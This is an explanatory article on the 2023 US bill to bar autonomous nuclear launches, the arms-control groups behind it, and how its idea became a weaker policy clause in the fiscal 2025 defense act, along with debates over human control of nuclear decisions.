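# The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation

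## US policy on nuclear launch decisions before the bill, and the two organizations

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 was a US bill that would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in April 2023 with Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican. Congress never passed it. A weaker provision on the same subject became law in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, and in June 2026 a Senate committee approved an outright prohibition. The Council for a Livable World, a lobbying group, was one of the bill's backers. Its sister organization, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, does research and public education.

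When the sponsors wrote their bill, US policy already required a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But that policy was set in documents that the executive branch could rewrite on its own.

### How a launch order works

Nuclear command and control is the usual name for the people, procedures, sensors and communications the United States would use to detect an attack and to give and carry out a launch order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

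In the case planners have worried about most, the launch process begins with a warning of an attack. Space Force radars and infrared satellites watch for missiles, and another system combines their data to assess whether an attack is under way. The two kinds of sensor are independent and work on different physical principles, so a fault in one kind should not by itself look like an attack.

The president then joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These advisers assess the possible attack and explain the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication"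 and not the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the research service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

If the president decides to launch, he can pick a prepared war plan from the "football", a case that a military aide keeps near him. If there is time, he can instead ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, to draw up a new plan. He proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes that he reportedly carries on a card known as the "biscuit". The order then goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and the crews of bombers, submarines and missile silos carry it out.

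Missiles launched from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to fire before the first warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. The president could also wait and retaliate after the attack, since US submarines would probably survive it. The president could also order a first strike, without such a deadline, because the United States has never adopted a no-first-use policy.

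### Where AI could enter

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists strategic warning, targeting and decision support as the three main entry points for AI. All three belong mostly to the early steps. Software could sift sensor data faster than analysts can, which could give the president a few more minutes. During the conference it could summarize the intelligence and recommend responses, and it could help STRATCOM work out a new plan.

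None of these uses formally takes the decision away from the president, but the worry is that he might base it on wrong information. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. AI could make the same kind of error, or miss a real attack. Su and colleagues add that there have been very few nuclear crises from which a system could learn. They also point to several studies and war games in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, contributed to escalation.

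Authentication and execution get less attention. Software could check the president's codes or relay the order to the forces. At the extreme, a machine could fire the weapons without a crew, or even without an order from the president. One possible reason a government would want this is that its leaders might trust machines more than people to execute a launch order. This reason appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress had created.

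### The policy in early 2023

The commission's first recommendation in that chapter was that the United States should "clearly and publicly affirm" its existing policy that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to include the affirmation in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, and to press Russia and China for the same commitment. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such pledges, but they still thought the pledges worthwhile, reasoning that a country has less incentive to build a risky automated launch system if it is confident that its rivals are not building one.

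They supported some uses of AI in nuclear command and control. In a footnote, they wrote that AI should assist with early warning, launch detection and checking sensors against one another to weed out false alarms.

The Biden administration took up the recommendation in its own words. In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published in October 2022, the Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise ends a paragraph on accidental and unauthorized launch, in which the department also wrote that US land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so.

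This wording covers more than the commission had asked for. The commission's formula concerned authorization, which is the president's own step. "Informing" adds the warning and advice that come before the president's decision, and "executing" adds the crews' actions after it. The department did not define "critical", so it is unclear whether a program's filtering of satellite data counts as a critical action or only the officer's report of the result does.

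The term "in the loop" doesn't settle the question either. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces the idea to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a person must select the specific targets and authorize the attack on them. A person "on the loop" can only step in to stop a weapon that acts by itself. Those definitions suit weapons but fit an early-warning network rather badly, because it doesn't engage targets. The association found that, as of July 2026, the nuclear powers had not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations.

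The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, is its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The department reissued it in January 2023, about three months before the bill. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons that apply lethal force need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some supervised defensive systems.

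The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, called this provision an "escape clause" in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). He also noticed a small change in the new text, which lets any one of the reviewing officials request the waiver, while the old wording implied that they had to request it together.

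The directive requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously" (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a human does not always have to be in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them.

The directive also does not contain the word "nuclear". On a plain reading, an autonomous nuclear launcher would count as an autonomous weapon system, so senior officials would have to review it and could approve it. The directive would probably not cover warning or advisory software, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

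A new administration could set aside the recommendation, the promise or the internal rule. The commission could only advise. As for the promise, each of the last four presidents had produced his own review early in his term, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review*. A deputy secretary signed the directive, and the department can change it without Congress's consent, though since the defense act for fiscal year 2024 the secretary has had to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive, within 90 days according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

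A president can also keep an inherited policy. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the human-in-the-loop promise in nearly the same words, in a report that the Arms Control Association quotes. This is some evidence that the policy has support in both parties, but weaker evidence of what a future president would do under pressure.

### What Congress can do about it

One way Congress can turn a policy into law is through a stand-alone bill. The bill must get through committee, pass both chambers in identical words, and either be signed by the president or win enough votes to override a veto. Most bills don't become law before the two-year Congress ends, so they lapse and their sponsors must start again.

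The usual alternative is to attach the proposal to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes it as one of the few "must-pass" bills in Congress. Members who could never get floor time for their own bill can offer it as an amendment to the NDAA. The act can also restrict the government. The version for fiscal year 2019, for example, effectively stopped federal agencies from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

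The effect of a clause in the act depends on its form. A "sense of Congress" records an opinion and obliges nobody to act. A statement of policy is a little firmer because it declares US policy, but it forbids no specific act and attaches no penalty. A funding prohibition forbids spending federal money on a stated activity. It is effective because, under the Constitution, the executive branch has only the money Congress provides. The sponsors of the 2023 bill chose a funding prohibition. Congress also uses milder versions of this form. In the act for fiscal year 2026, it withheld certain Air Force funds until the service reported on its plans for an airborne command post, part of the nuclear command system.

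The House and the Senate write separate versions of the NDAA, which often differ a good deal. In 2026, for example, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the House text on autonomous weapons as "sparer" than the Senate's. Negotiators, mostly from the two armed services committees, settle on a single text in a formal conference or informal talks, and both chambers then vote on it. The negotiators can keep, soften or drop a clause that only one chamber has adopted.

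### The Center and the Council

The Council is the older of the two organizations. Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then opposed using the bomb on Japan, founded it in 1962. According to Penn Libraries, it was first called the Council for Abolishing War and took its present name that December. Szilard had concluded that neither "the sweet voice of reason" nor campaign contributions would move Washington alone, but that the two together might.

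The Council for a Livable World still works on that theory. It lobbies Congress, endorses candidates and supports them through a political action committee. The Council says it has helped elect more than 400 members of Congress since 1962 and raised $1.5 million for candidates in the 2020 elections.

The Center was founded in 1980 and does the research and education. The two organizations are separate because of tax law. The Center is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may not support candidates and may lobby only to a limited extent. The Council is a 501(c)(4) organization, which can lobby freely and take some part in elections, but its donors get no deduction. The Council, rather than the Center, endorsed the 2023 bill.

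In practice the two organizations operate almost as one. They share an office suite in Washington and an executive director, former Massachusetts congressman John Tierney. The Center announced his appointment to both posts in *Former Congressman John Tierney named Executive Director* (2016). He was still speaking for both in February 2026, in a statement on Iran in the Council for a Livable World's *Press Releases*.

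AI is a small part of both organizations' work. The Center's website has standing sections on missile defense, nuclear testing, no first use, Pentagon spending, and biological and chemical weapons, but none on AI. In spring 2026, its staff talked to the press about Iran, the Pentagon budget and nuclear forces. The Council for a Livable World's *Legislative Achievements* range from arms control treaties and the 1992 moratorium on nuclear tests to the defeat of a "bunker buster" warhead, but include nothing on AI. For both groups, the 2023 bill looks like an extension of their earlier work on the risk of nuclear war.

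The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) is a short introduction to artificial intelligence, published that November and updated in December 2024. Much of it explains terms such as machine learning and computer vision. The rest concerns proliferation: AI might make nuclear materials easier to obtain, users have tricked chatbots into bypassing their safeguards, and in 2022 a drug-discovery system generated a long list of novel chemical nerve agents.

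The Center's fact sheet covers nuclear command and control in two sentences. The Center first writes that policymakers have already acted to prevent any push to "prematurely integrate" AI into it, out of concern that this could be too destabilizing. The word "prematurely" suggests an objection to haste more than to AI itself. The second sentence gives the only example, the November 2024 meeting at which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That statement covers only the decision, so it is narrower than the 2022 review's promise about informing and executing. Like the review, it does not bind later presidents. The fact sheet does not mention the 2023 bill.

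## What the 2023 bill would have prohibited, and who supported and opposed it

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* has four sections. Section 1 gives the title, Section 2 lists nine findings as reasons for the bill, and Section 3 gives an opinion in a two-part "sense of Congress". Only Section 4, the funding prohibition, would have been legally binding. The Senate version has only small differences in wording.

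### The findings and the sense of Congress

Several of the bill's findings show that the rule would match commitments the government had already made. The sponsors quoted the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the 2021 commission's recommendation, and the State Department's February 2023 declaration on military AI. The declaration called on states to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons.

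In the other findings, the sponsors made a legal and moral case. They cited a treaty rule against using weapons in ways that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage, and a passage in the Pentagon's law of war manual on commanders' duty to reduce such harm. They quoted a 2021 report in which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic argued that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. They also listed the effects of a large nuclear war, from firestorms to agricultural failure, and concluded that international humanitarian law requires human control and human legal judgment in nuclear command and control.

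This legal argument is rather weak. The proportionality rule concerns the harm a weapon does to civilians, and a warhead does the same damage whether a person or a machine launches it. The sponsors presumably thought that only a person could properly weigh that harm beforehand, but they didn't state this in the findings.

The bill would have declared, in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" provision, that nuclear weapons systems without meaningful human control "cannot properly adhere to international humanitarian law" and that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

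### The spending ban

Section 4 would have prohibited spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to "select or engage targets for the purposes of launching" one, using an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control. The ban covered money for "any fiscal year", so it would not have needed renewal, and it had no waiver like the one in Directive 3000.09.

The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from that directive, so it covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without an operator's input. The Department of Defense includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so a nuclear launcher with a person "on the loop" would count as autonomous.

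The sponsors fixed this definition "as in effect on the date of the enactment of this Act". Otherwise the department could have narrowed the ban by rewriting its own glossary. Its one rewrite before the bill would not have narrowed the ban. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the directive's 2012 and 2023 editions and found that the department had deleted the word "human" before "operator", but had also defined an operator as a person. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 might change more, but it could not have altered the ban if Congress had passed the bill in 2023.

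The directive's revision seems to have confused the Senate drafters. The Senate bill's first finding dates the directive to November 2012 but gives the definition in its 2023 wording. The error would have had no legal effect, because Section 4 refers to whichever edition was in force on the day of enactment.

The sponsors defined meaningful human control themselves, as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use". This is more specific than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. Merely switching on a system that then picked its own targets would not meet the bill's standard.

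The bill does not define "control". Suppose an officer has one minute to approve a list of targets that software has drawn up. The officer formally controls the selection, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the bill.

The word "use" is also ambiguous. The heading of Section 4 refers to deploying nuclear weapons, but the rule itself covers only money spent "to use" a system. Read literally, the rule would have let the Pentagon design and build an autonomous launcher and would have applied only once the launcher entered service. In practice, it would probably have discouraged development too, since there is little point in paying for a launcher that nobody may legally use.

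### What the bill left out

Despite the bill's title, Section 4 does not mention artificial intelligence. It would have applied to a simple automatic trigger with no machine learning, but not to a very capable AI outside a weapon system. The government could still have used software to analyze satellite data, warn of an attack, brief the president and recommend a response.

The bill is narrower than the policy it was meant to protect. The 2022 review promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it, but Section 4 does not cover informing it. Some press coverage overstated the bill's scope. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* described the bill as seeking a human element in "all protocols and systems" governing US nuclear devices.

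In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, a post on the Center's blog, policy intern Higgins (2025) argued that human control of the final decision may not be enough to prevent a disaster. People who often work with AI can come to rely on it too much and hesitate to overrule it, a tendency known as automation bias. Higgins proposed three safeguards that the bill would not have required: independent sources that decision-makers can always check an AI's conclusions against, warning systems that still work if the AI fails, and several algorithms trained on different data.

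The bill also contains no penalty or reporting requirement, so Congress would have had to learn of any violation through its ordinary oversight of nuclear programs. The sponsors quoted the commission's advice to seek similar commitments from Russia and China, but the bill does not direct the president to do so.

### The bill's course in Congress

Lieu introduced the House bill, H.R. 2894, on April 26, 2023, with Buck and Beyer. It went to the House Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees. Markey introduced the Senate version, S. 1394, on May 1, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. His cosponsors were Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley and independent Bernie Sanders.

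The House bill eventually had 25 cosponsors, 20 Democrats and five Republicans, according to the bill tracker LegiScan (2023). The Republicans were Buck, Alexander Mooney of West Virginia, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Zachary Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York. The Democrats included Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib from the party's left and Chrissy Houlahan and Seth Moulton from closer to its center. No Republican cosponsored the Senate version.

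Neither version got any further. LegiScan lists no action in the House after the referral, and ProPublica (2023) lists none in the Senate. Both versions lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA (2023), a database of AI laws and policies, marks the bill as defunct. By then, its supporters had begun pursuing the idea through the NDAA.

The sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced the bill. Lieu put more than 20 bipartisan proposals into a large AI package in April 2026, but the aims his office listed in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) include nothing on nuclear launch. Beyer moved to a broader approach in July 2026, when he joined Representatives Barrett and Jacobs in a bill that, according to the Office of Rep. Barrett, would require meaningful human involvement before autonomous or AI-enabled weapons are used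 for lethal force.

### Who endorsed it

The Council for a Livable World endorsed the bill "wholeheartedly" on May 3, 2023, in a statement by its executive director, John Tierney. His main reason was that it would reduce the risk of AI causing a nuclear launch by mistake. He also thought that the people who oversee the country's most destructive weapons should constantly look for ways to make them safer, "including from advancing technology". He called putting the Pentagon's existing policy into law "one more necessary step" and urged his former colleagues in both parties to sign on.

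Tierney made the proposal sound broader than it was. He said the 2021 commission had recommended a human in the loop "at all stages of the nuclear launch process". The commission's recommendation concerned only authorization, and the bill would have covered only targeting and launch.

There is no sign that the Center endorsed the bill separately. The sponsors' press release, which the local news site Framingham Source republished, lists no endorsing organizations. Neither the Center's fact sheet on AI nor Higgins's post, which is about human control of nuclear decisions, mentions the bill. The lack of a separate endorsement is consistent with how the two groups divide their work.

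Kai Bird, co-author of the biography behind the film *Oppenheimer*, endorsed the bill in July 2023, Fox News reported. Bird expected it to show the world that the United States would never take "the reckless step of automating our nuclear command and control". That description also goes further than the bill's text, which would have allowed considerable automation in warning and communications.

### Whether the bill only repeated existing policy

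The sponsors said the bill would "codify" what the Pentagon was already doing, which invites the objection that it would have changed nothing. That objection looks somewhat stronger now than in 2023, because the Trump administration has kept the human-in-the-loop promise.

The sponsors wrote in their press release that the bill would protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy" that let AI make launch decisions. A president can drop a policy without Congress, but both chambers must vote to repeal a law.

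In the bill's findings, the sponsors quoted a sentence on nuclear weapons from the State Department's declaration. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, pointed out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the current version of the declaration no longer contains that sentence. He considers "changeable national policies" inadequate and wants legislation and international agreements.

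The example is limited, though, because the declaration was a set of voluntary guidelines for many countries, and removing the sentence did not change how the United States controls its own weapons. In 2024 the US government endorsed nearly the same sentence at an international summit in South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association.

On balance, the sponsors' answer is convincing for the launch itself but much less so for the rest of the policy. A later administration could have removed people from the warning stage, or let the president rely on a single AI system's advice, without violating Section 4.

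### The deterrence objection

Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, and Adam Lowther, both of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, argued in 19FortyFive's *The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation* that the bill would change too much.

McGiffin and Lowther argued that a country deters a nuclear attack only if its enemy believes the order to retaliate will get through. With newer weapons such as hypersonic glide vehicles, planners can no longer count on the usual 15 to 30 minutes of warning. Machine learning could recover some of that time by processing data faster and more accurately, which would make retaliation more certain and a first strike less attractive. They believed the bill, which they described as banning "any artificial intelligence" in the decision system, would hinder this kind of automation.

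Section 4 would not have banned programs that detect missiles or relay orders, because it applies only to weapon systems that select and engage targets. Whether it would have covered planning software is less clear, because the ban also covers selecting targets and the directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary. But even if a planning tool counted as part of a weapon, officers could still have used it as long as people controlled the choice of targets and the launch.

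The objection applies more strongly to another of McGiffin and Lowther's proposals. They suggested that the country may need to move the president's decision from the middle of the launch process to the start. The president would choose responses to possible situations before any crisis, and algorithms would help carry them out if one of those situations arose. They compared this to an advance medical directive, which tells doctors what a patient wants if the patient can no longer speak. Their other model was Perimeter, a Soviet system from the early 1980s. They wrote that, once activated, it launches missiles automatically if the forces lose contact with the leadership.

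The sponsors clearly meant to forbid a system that would fire at targets the president had chosen in advance, but with no further human decision to launch. The bill requires human control of the time of use, and in such a system a machine would determine when to launch.

Yet the borrowed definition may leave a loophole. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected, even if the machine handles the "timing of when to fire". A government lawyer could argue that a launcher with a fixed list of targets is semi-autonomous and so outside the ban. The argument would be weaker if the machine had to choose among several prepared responses, because it would then arguably be selecting targets itself. The sponsors could have closed the loophole by applying the ban to any automated launch.

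The medical comparison leaves out that doctors judge whether the patient's condition matches the directive, whereas software would make that judgment in a fully automated launch system. This difference is important to whether the United States should want such a system, because a false alarm like the Soviet one in 1983 could start a war with nobody in a position to stop it.

The need for the system is also debatable. US submarines seem likely to survive a first strike, although McGiffin and Lowther wrote of the "widespread vulnerability" of US bombers and submarines. If the submarines survived, the president could wait and retaliate later. The United States also has the E-4B, a flying command center designed for the president and defense secretary to use if an enemy destroys the centers on the ground, according to the Congressional Research Service. The case for automation is strongest if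 an attack kills the president and everyone who could take over before any of them can give an order.

McGiffin and Lowther also thought the United States should stop telling Russia and China what it will not do, because uncertainty helps to deter them. But the Pentagon had already published its promise in 2022, so the bill would have revealed little. It would have added some assurance that the next president could not quietly reverse the promise.

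They also called it naive to expect Russia and China to follow the American example, and argued that giving up even the possibility of an automated system would leave the two countries no reason to negotiate. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, instead recommended putting the policy into law to build confidence with China.

China joined the November 2024 statement on human control before Congress had passed any law on the subject. This suggests that China did not need American legislation in order to cooperate, at least on a statement that nobody can verify. Russia has been more resistant to the bill's terminology. In December 2024 it opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it.

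## How the proposal became Section 1638 of the 2025 defense act

### The 2023 amendments

In June 2023, two months after introducing the bill, Lieu tried to add its main rule to the NDAA for fiscal year 2024. His House amendment, *Requirement for Meaningful Human Control to Launch Nuclear Weapons* (2023), would have required the defense secretary to ensure that "meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon". It lacked the bill's funding prohibition but was stronger in one way. It applied to every nuclear launch, not only those by an autonomous weapons system, so the Pentagon could not have avoided it by classifying a launcher as semi-autonomous.

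The June version kept the bill's definition of meaningful human control. On July 10, Lieu cut the definition and left a single sentence. He may have hoped a shorter text would attract less opposition, but omitting the definition would also have let the Pentagon decide what "meaningful" meant.

Two Republicans, Ciscomani and Nunn, supported the amendment along with Beyer, Houlahan, Moulton and Tlaib, according to Kasperowicz's *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill* (2023), a Fox News article. Representative Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a broader measure to make the Pentagon follow the State Department's declaration on military AI, which then still included its sentence on nuclear weapons.

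In the Senate, Markey filed more than a dozen amendments to the NDAA, including one based on the 2023 bill, according to Fox News' *Massachusetts Democrat calls for legislation to keep artificial intelligence away from nuclear button* (2023). Kai Bird's endorsement was part of the campaign for this amendment. Fox News reported that Bird met Markey on July 20, the day before *Oppenheimer* opened, and that Markey then urged his colleagues to vote for the amendment the following week.

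Neither man's amendment seems to have made it into the bill his chamber passed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2023), which compares the two bills, lists no provision on human control of launches in either, and the Center's *Final Summary* (2023) of the act Congress passed in December lists none. The Center covered only some provisions, but it included one as small as a briefing on reusing plutonium cores, so it would probably have included one on human control of launches.

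House members proposed more than 1,300 amendments that year. The House allowed votes on a little over 370 and adopted 352, according to the Office of Rep. Hal Rogers. Almost all amendments that got a vote passed, so Lieu's probably never got one. The odds were worse in the Senate, where 121 of more than 944 amendments succeeded.

Lieu tried again in September with the annual bill that funds the Pentagon. His *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023) would have barred the use of the bill's money "to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control". Like the 2023 bill, it was a funding prohibition, but it covered only money from that year's act, so Congress would have had to renew it every year. It did not become law either.

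### From "human in the loop" to "positive human actions"

The idea got further in 2024, in a weaker form. In May, the House Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA for fiscal year 2025. According to the Center's *Summary* (2024), a new Section 1627 in the bill declared a US policy of keeping a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear weapons decisions. The section stated a policy but didn't prohibit anything, which probably made it easier to accept, since the Pentagon had published much the same policy in 2022.

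There is little sign of controversy over Section 1627. The committee approved the bill 57 to 1. The Space Foundation's *House Armed Services Committee FY25 NDAA Full Committee Markup* (2024) reports that members adopted a package of amendments on strategic forces by voice vote and without debate. It is unclear whether Section 1627 was in that package or in the bill from the start. The full House passed the bill in June, 217 to 199.

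The Senate committee's bill had no equivalent, as the Center's *Comparative Summary* noted. In July, Markey tried to add one with Sanders, Warren and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, but the Senate did not adopt it. Markey's one-sentence *Statement of Policy with Respect to Nuclear Weapons* (2024) takes nearly all its wording from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, including the phrase "informing and executing". Markey, too, was now asking for a statement of policy instead of a funding prohibition.

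The negotiators therefore had a House provision but no Senate counterpart. The leaders of the two armed services committees released their compromise on December 7, 2024, according to Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024). They kept the House provision, renumbered it as Section 1638, and replaced "human in the loop" with "positive human actions". The House passed the compromise 281 to 140. The Senate passed it 85 to 14 on December 18, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reed, Wicker Praise Senate Passage of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* (2024). President Biden signed it later that month.

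The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* of the act notes the change in wording but does not explain it. The negotiators may have wanted to leave room for AI in early warning, which Congress praises elsewhere in the section. A promise to keep a human in the loop for everything critical to informing the president might have restricted that use. The negotiators may also have wanted a plainer phrase than "in the loop".

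### What Section 1638 covers

Section 1638 begins with a sense of Congress that is mostly favorable to AI (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Congress wrote that "considered use" of AI could make early warning networks and strategic communications more secure, make planning more efficient in ways that reduce collateral damage, and improve the models scientists use to maintain the warhead stockpile. Congress also urged "particular care" so that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

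In the statement of policy that follows, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and named three ways it could do so. AI could interfere with the functioning of weapons systems, interfere with the checks that confirm an order comes from the command authorities, or undermine the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons.

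Congress did not define "positive human actions." The natural reading is that a person must do something, such as turn a key, before a weapon can launch. A system that fired unless an officer stopped it would not meet this standard, and neither would a fully automated version of McGiffin and Lowther's plan for responses chosen in advance. The new phrase seems about as strict as the old one for the launch itself.

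Section 1638 is much narrower about what comes before the launch. The 2022 review's promise covered both "informing and executing" the president's decision, but Section 1638 mentions only execution. If AI filtered all the warning data and recommended a strike, the president approved it within minutes, and crews turned their keys, every step would be consistent with the policy on positive human actions. Congress also did not state that a human must make the decision. It seems to have assumed that the president would.

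Section 1638 differs from the 2023 bill in scope as well as in force. It applies only to AI, so unlike the bill, it excludes a launcher with a simple automatic trigger. But it covers software that authenticates launch orders, which the bill probably did not.

Section 1638 is law, so no president can repeal it alone. But it does not bar spending, set a penalty or require a report. It also uses "should" rather than "must", and officials who wanted to automate a launcher could argue that their system was reliable enough not to compromise any safeguard. Probably no one could take them to court. The section's value is mostly political, because members of Congress can cite it when they question officials about a program, and a later Congress can build on it.

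Some supporters described the section as stronger than it is. In *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy called it a directive that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", a phrase that is not in the section. The group wanted the next year's act to extend the policy to all strategic decisions about escalating a conflict, nuclear or not.

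### Who claims credit

Encode, another AI advocacy group, claimed the most credit. It wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it had helped develop key parts of the provision and had worked with the offices of both armed services committees. It also claimed to have led a coalition that included former defense officials, AI safety researchers and arms control experts, but did not name them. Among members of Congress, it credited Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who sits on the House committee that approved Section 1627.

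The legislative record broadly supports crediting Lieu and Markey. They had pushed for a law since April 2023 and tried at least three times to attach one to a larger bill before the negotiators wrote Section 1638. The record is less clear about who first drafted Section 1627. Markey's 2024 amendment came about six weeks after the House passed that section, so it wasn't the source.

Encode's description partly overstates the result. It called Section 1638 the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and control, although the 2022 review's promise already covered any automation of the critical steps, including by AI. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, made a narrower and better-supported claim that there had been "zero laws" on the subject. Encode also wrote that the measure keeps the final authorization under human control, but the negotiators wrote about execution.

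Neither the Center nor the Council appears to have claimed credit for the provision. The Center followed it from the House committee to the final act and published comparisons that show how the wording changed, but these were neutral summaries with no sign of lobbying. The Council was free to lobby for the provision, but its list of legislative achievements doesn't include it. Either group could have belonged to Encode's unnamed coalition, though there is no evidence that either did.

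### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Many specialists doubt that requiring a human in the loop would give the president a real choice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) imagined a warning system in which AI does everything from processing the satellite data to sending the president a confident recommendation. The president makes the final decision, so a human is technically in the loop. But he has no other information, and automation bias would incline him to trust the recommendation.

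As an example of how this could go wrong, Lin cites a false alarm from November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classed the false alarm as a real attack. Somebody had to look beyond that data to catch the error.

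Short deadlines make such checks harder, and Section 1638 does not lengthen them. Higgins, writing on the Center's blog, wanted the government to use AI to create more time for decisions, and warned that AI could leave less time if countries rush to automate their responses. Lin pointed out that the weapons also matter, because a country without vulnerable silo missiles would have less reason to launch on warning. A false alarm would then be less dangerous, whatever software produced it.

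AI can also influence the president from outside the nuclear system. This is Shanahan's main concern in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and far more ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. An analyst might use a chatbot to assess a conventional crisis, and that assessment might later shape the nuclear options without anyone mentioning the chatbot. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

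Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang described a related danger in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). An enemy's command posts may control both conventional and nuclear forces. Planning software for a conventional war could recommend bombing one without giving enough weight to its nuclear role, and the enemy could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. This could happen even with humans making every nuclear decision on both sides. Among other measures, Klare and Liang propose keeping early warning systems separate from the systems that authorize nuclear use, so that a person has to pass information from one to the other. This proposal is more specific than anything in Section 1638.

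The Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reports that workshop participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for assessing proposals to add AI to nuclear command and control. They also found no agreement on what promises of human control mean in practice. Congress did not use Section 1638 to order the Pentagon to write such guidance.

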